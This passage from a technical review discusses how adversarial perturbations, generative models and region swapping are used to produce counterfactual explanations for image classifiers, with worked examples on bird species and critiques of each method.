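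However, people recognised the image's original class rather than its new one. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. An untargeted perturbation contains the object's features with their signs reversed, so adding it to the photograph reduces the contrast of those features. They describe subtracting a frog-shaped pattern from a picture of a tree frog, which changed the network's answer to "African chameleon". For the Cardinal, a masking perturbation might show the crest and beak that support "Cardinal", but it would contain no plain head or black beak.

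Targeted attacks more often produced the "generation effect", in which the perturbation adds features of another class. Those added features are the half of the explanation that the counter-class is supposed to supply. This is another reason to target the nearest class once a search has identified it, even if an untargeted attack would have reached the same class.

Averaging across 270 networks also changes what is being explained, because the features that remain are those the networks share. If one ResNet-152 relies on something unusual, such as snowy branches, averaging could remove the evidence of it.

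Akhtar and colleagues keep to a single network and average over images instead. They compute one perturbation that moves many photographs of, for example, ostriches towards a chosen label, such as German Shepherd. A pattern that works on many photographs can't depend on the details of any one, so regular shapes emerge. To explain the network rather than attack it, they also strengthen the regions that most activate its deeper layers. The resulting patterns show what the network associates with a class in general, but not why it chose that class for a particular bird.

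### Keeping the change on the bird

A small change to the pixels can alter a decision because the network amplifies the change. If each layer doubled it, ten layers would multiply it by 1,024. An attack is designed to find the changes that grow most, and these need not follow the outline of a bird in the image.

Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, limit this growth by penalising changes in the network's middle layers. Their attack minimises:

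$$(M(x') - T)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l \in L} \|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

The margin $M$ is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The target $T$ is below zero, so the first term pushes the image into another class. The last term keeps the pixels close to the original. The middle term, the perceptual loss, adds up how much the outputs $C^{(l)}$ of the chosen layers have changed, so it penalizes reaching the new class through large changes in those outputs.

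The perturbation then concentrates on objects and leaves most of the background unchanged. It is still invisible to the eye, so Elliott and colleagues map it by averaging the squared change over each pixel's three colour values and blurring the result. In a picture of a butterfly among flowers, the map highlights the butterfly.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, boxes drawn from the map located the object with an error of 0.526 when only the earliest layer was penalised and 0.425 with the best block of middle layers. Another test measured how often the map's strongest point fell on the right object. Adding the perceptual loss raised the success rate from 83.4 to 85.1 percent at the original image size and from 87.1 to 90.8 percent on resized images. These gains are modest, and all of the figures may overstate performance because they use the best amount of blurring for each setting.

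The result is a saliency map, so Gulshad and Smeulders' objection to such maps applies here too. It might highlight the Cardinal's head without showing whether the head should become plain or turn another colour. The attributes show which property should change, but not where it is in the image. Combining the two would be natural, though the attributes would then have to come from the same constrained perturbation as the map.

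The constraint could also make a poor classifier look better than it is. Suppose a network recognises Pine Grosbeaks mainly by snow. If the penalty discourages the perturbation from changing the background, the map will highlight the bird. Changing the bird would still alter the decision, but the map would not show that changing the snow alters it more easily.

### Redrawing the bird

A generative model can make the change visible to people. *CDeepEx*, by Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, uses one to answer questions of the form "Why not class B?" The method first finds the code from which the model reproduces the original image. It then looks for the nearest code at which the classifier scores the original class and class B equally, with every other class lower. Because each code produces a realistic image, the search can't reach that tie by just adding scattered noise.

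The gap at the top of a handwritten 4 explained why it wasn't a 9. The requirement that all other classes score lower also matters. In the four-class example, A and B tie at a point where C already scores higher than both, so an explanation based on that point would describe a change that never leads to B.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, start from the classifier's own features instead of the generator's code. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror. Because a network's final layer is linear, the boundary is flat in the space of its last features, so the nearest point on it has an exact formula. With $w$ and $b$ as the differences between the two classes' weights and biases, a point on the path from the original features $z_s$ to their reflection is:

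$$z_k = z_s - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z_s + b}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

At $k = 0$ the features are the original ones, at $k = 0.5$ they lie on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ they are reflected across it, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. The published formula omits a division by the length of $w$, so it is correct only when that length is 1. For example, if $w$ is (3, 4) and the counter-class trails by 10 points, the boundary is 2 units away and the reflection is 4 units away, but the published formula would put them at 10 and 20.

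A generator then learns to produce an image for every point on the path. For a Cardinal, the images might show the crest shrinking and the beak darkening as $k$ rises, and the classifier's prediction would change halfway along the path. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that most earlier generative methods rely on outside encoders, so they don't follow the classifier's actual boundaries.

During training, they first rewarded the generator for keeping the new image close to the original in pixel values, which is the usual way to ensure a small change. The generator was meant to draw visible counterfactuals, but it began to make adversarial examples by adding invisible noise that changed the classifier's answer. They replaced the reward with a rule about proportions. If a point on the path is twice as far from a real example of the counter-class as from the original in feature space, the distances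 between the corresponding images should have roughly the same ratio.

Mirror-CFE also suggests another way to define the nearest counter-class. For a network with 200 bird species, one could use the final layer's weights to compute the distance to each of the 199 boundaries in feature space, without running an attack. The smallest distance gives the exact nearest class in feature space, by the argument given earlier for linear classifiers, but a different class may be nearest in pixel space. There might also be no image that produces the reflected point. For example, a ResNet's final features can't be negative, but a reflected point may contain negative values.

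### Choosing which causes may change

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returns to the targeted attack but restricts what it can change. It divides the influences on an image into causal factors, which determine the class, and spurious factors, which accompany it. In a photo of a bird, the shape of the head would be causal and the snow on the branch spurious.

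Their method, CECAS, works as follows:

1. A separate model learns to split the classifier's features into a causal part and a spurious part.
2. An auxiliary classifier learns to predict the class from the spurious part alone.
3. A targeted attack moves the image towards the chosen class in small gradient steps. At each step, a penalty discourages any change in the auxiliary classifier's output.
4. A diffusion model adds noise to the image and removes it again before the classifier sees it, which filters out fine adversarial patterns.
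5. A final stage compares the original photograph with a second counterfactual, which a penalty on the l1 norm keeps close to the original, and marks the pixels that differ. It then uses the marks to restore the original detail elsewhere in the first counterfactual.

The rule for step 3 is the targeted IFGSM rule with one more gradient inside the sign:

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\left\{x^{i} - \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{i}), t) + \nabla_x L_S(x^{i})\right)\right\}$$

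Here $t$ is the target class, Π keeps the image within the budget and $L_S$ is the penalty. Suppose brightening a pixel on the branch would make the network more likely to predict Pine Grosbeak, with a gradient of −0.3, but would also change the spurious part, which adds a penalty gradient of 0.5. The sum is 0.2, so the step darkens the pixel instead. The penalty is at its lowest on the original photograph, so it has no effect until the background starts to change.

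This should produce cleaner pictures, but it requires deciding what the explanation is for. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on spurious factors, and argue that changing them rarely gives a useful explanation. That is reasonable if the explanation is meant to show how to change the outcome. But someone who wants to know why a network mistook a Cardinal for a Pine Grosbeak may need to know about the snow, which CECAS would leave unchanged while altering the bird's head.

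The separation in step 1 is also uncertain because it assumes that causal and spurious factors are independent. If nearly all the Pine Grosbeaks in the training photographs sit on snowy branches, plain heads and snow occur together, and a model designed to find independent factors may separate them incorrectly.

### Did the classifier use what the picture shows?

A generator can add changes that did not affect the classifier's decision. If it has learned that Pine Grosbeaks and snow go together, it may whiten the branch while it darkens the beak, even when the classifier ignores branches. A viewer would see both changes and could not tell which one mattered. This problem resembles the common-cause objection to attributes, except that people may be less suspicious of a convincing picture than of a list of numbers.

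Feghahati and colleagues reply that every explanation people can understand adds some bias, because the only unbiased account of a decision is the full sequence of calculations, which nobody can read. They consider a model of natural images less intrusive than a model trained to produce sentences or named concepts, partly because one can train and test it separately from the classifier. In their experiments, the method revealed that a network trained to recognise hair colour was detecting eye colour instead. The other methods they tried did not find this.

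They also point out that the picture exposes a problem with the classifier if it shows a change that makes no sense for the task. A sensible change doesn't rule out other faults, because the method shows only one of many changes that would alter the answer. For example, a generated Pine Grosbeak with a black beak doesn't prove that the network ignores snow.

Undoing the changes in the generated picture one at a time tests which of them affect the classifier's decision. Suppose the picture shows a plain head, a black beak and a snowy branch, and the classifier prefers Pine Grosbeak to Cardinal by 1 point. Restoring the original branch leaves the lead at 1, restoring the red beak reduces it to 0.6, and restoring the crest puts Cardinal ahead by 0.8. The change to the branch therefore did not affect the lead, and the change to the head decided the outcome. This tests the classifier directly,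 but it has two limitations. A pasted patch may create edges that affect the result, and when two changes are each sufficient, undoing either one alone does not change the predicted class.

A more practical test of counterfactual images is whether they help repair a classifier. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for stopping networks from relying on shortcuts such as watermarks or backgrounds. The most consistently effective method added counterfactual images to the training data. This suggests that such images capture something the classifiers had relied on. It doesn't show that every visible change mattered, because an image with a few irrelevant changes could still be useful for training.

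### Swapping regions with a real photograph

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues proposed a region-swapping method that doesn't use a generator. The network divides a photograph into a grid of feature cells, and the method replaces some of them with cells from a photograph of the counter-class. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the search as greedy and exhaustive. It tries all the possible replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. In a seven-by-seven grid, each photograph has 49 cells, so the first round has 2,401 possible swaps. The method stops when the classifier's predicted class changes.

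The explanation consists of two real image regions, such as the heads of the Cardinal and a Pine Grosbeak, and the swap actually intervenes on the classifier's features. Freiesleben uses this work as evidence against Browne and Swift, because it gives meaningful counterfactuals for images without first translating hidden features into concepts.

Gulshad and Smeulders object that the two photographs must match in pose, scale and lighting. The search can take a cell from anywhere in the second photograph, so the heads don't need to be in the same place. But if one bird faces the camera and the other faces away, no cell contains a matching head. If the lighting differs, a swap could also succeed because of the cell's brightness rather than the shape of the beak. The objection is fair, though it concerns the choice of photograph more than the idea of swapping.

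Chowdhury and colleagues also report that region swaps often produce images that are hard for people to interpret, and that the search frequently fails to find a change of class. A later version looks for the single most meaningful region to replace. A species difference spread over the whole plumage would remain difficult for either version, because no single region contains it.

The attribute method could supply the photograph that region swapping needs, since its last step already returns a real bird of the counter-class, such as a male merganser for the male Mallard. Swapping regions between the two photographs would show which region changes the classifier's answer, and the attributes could describe the difference. The bird dataset's keypoints could help exclude photographs with mismatched poses.
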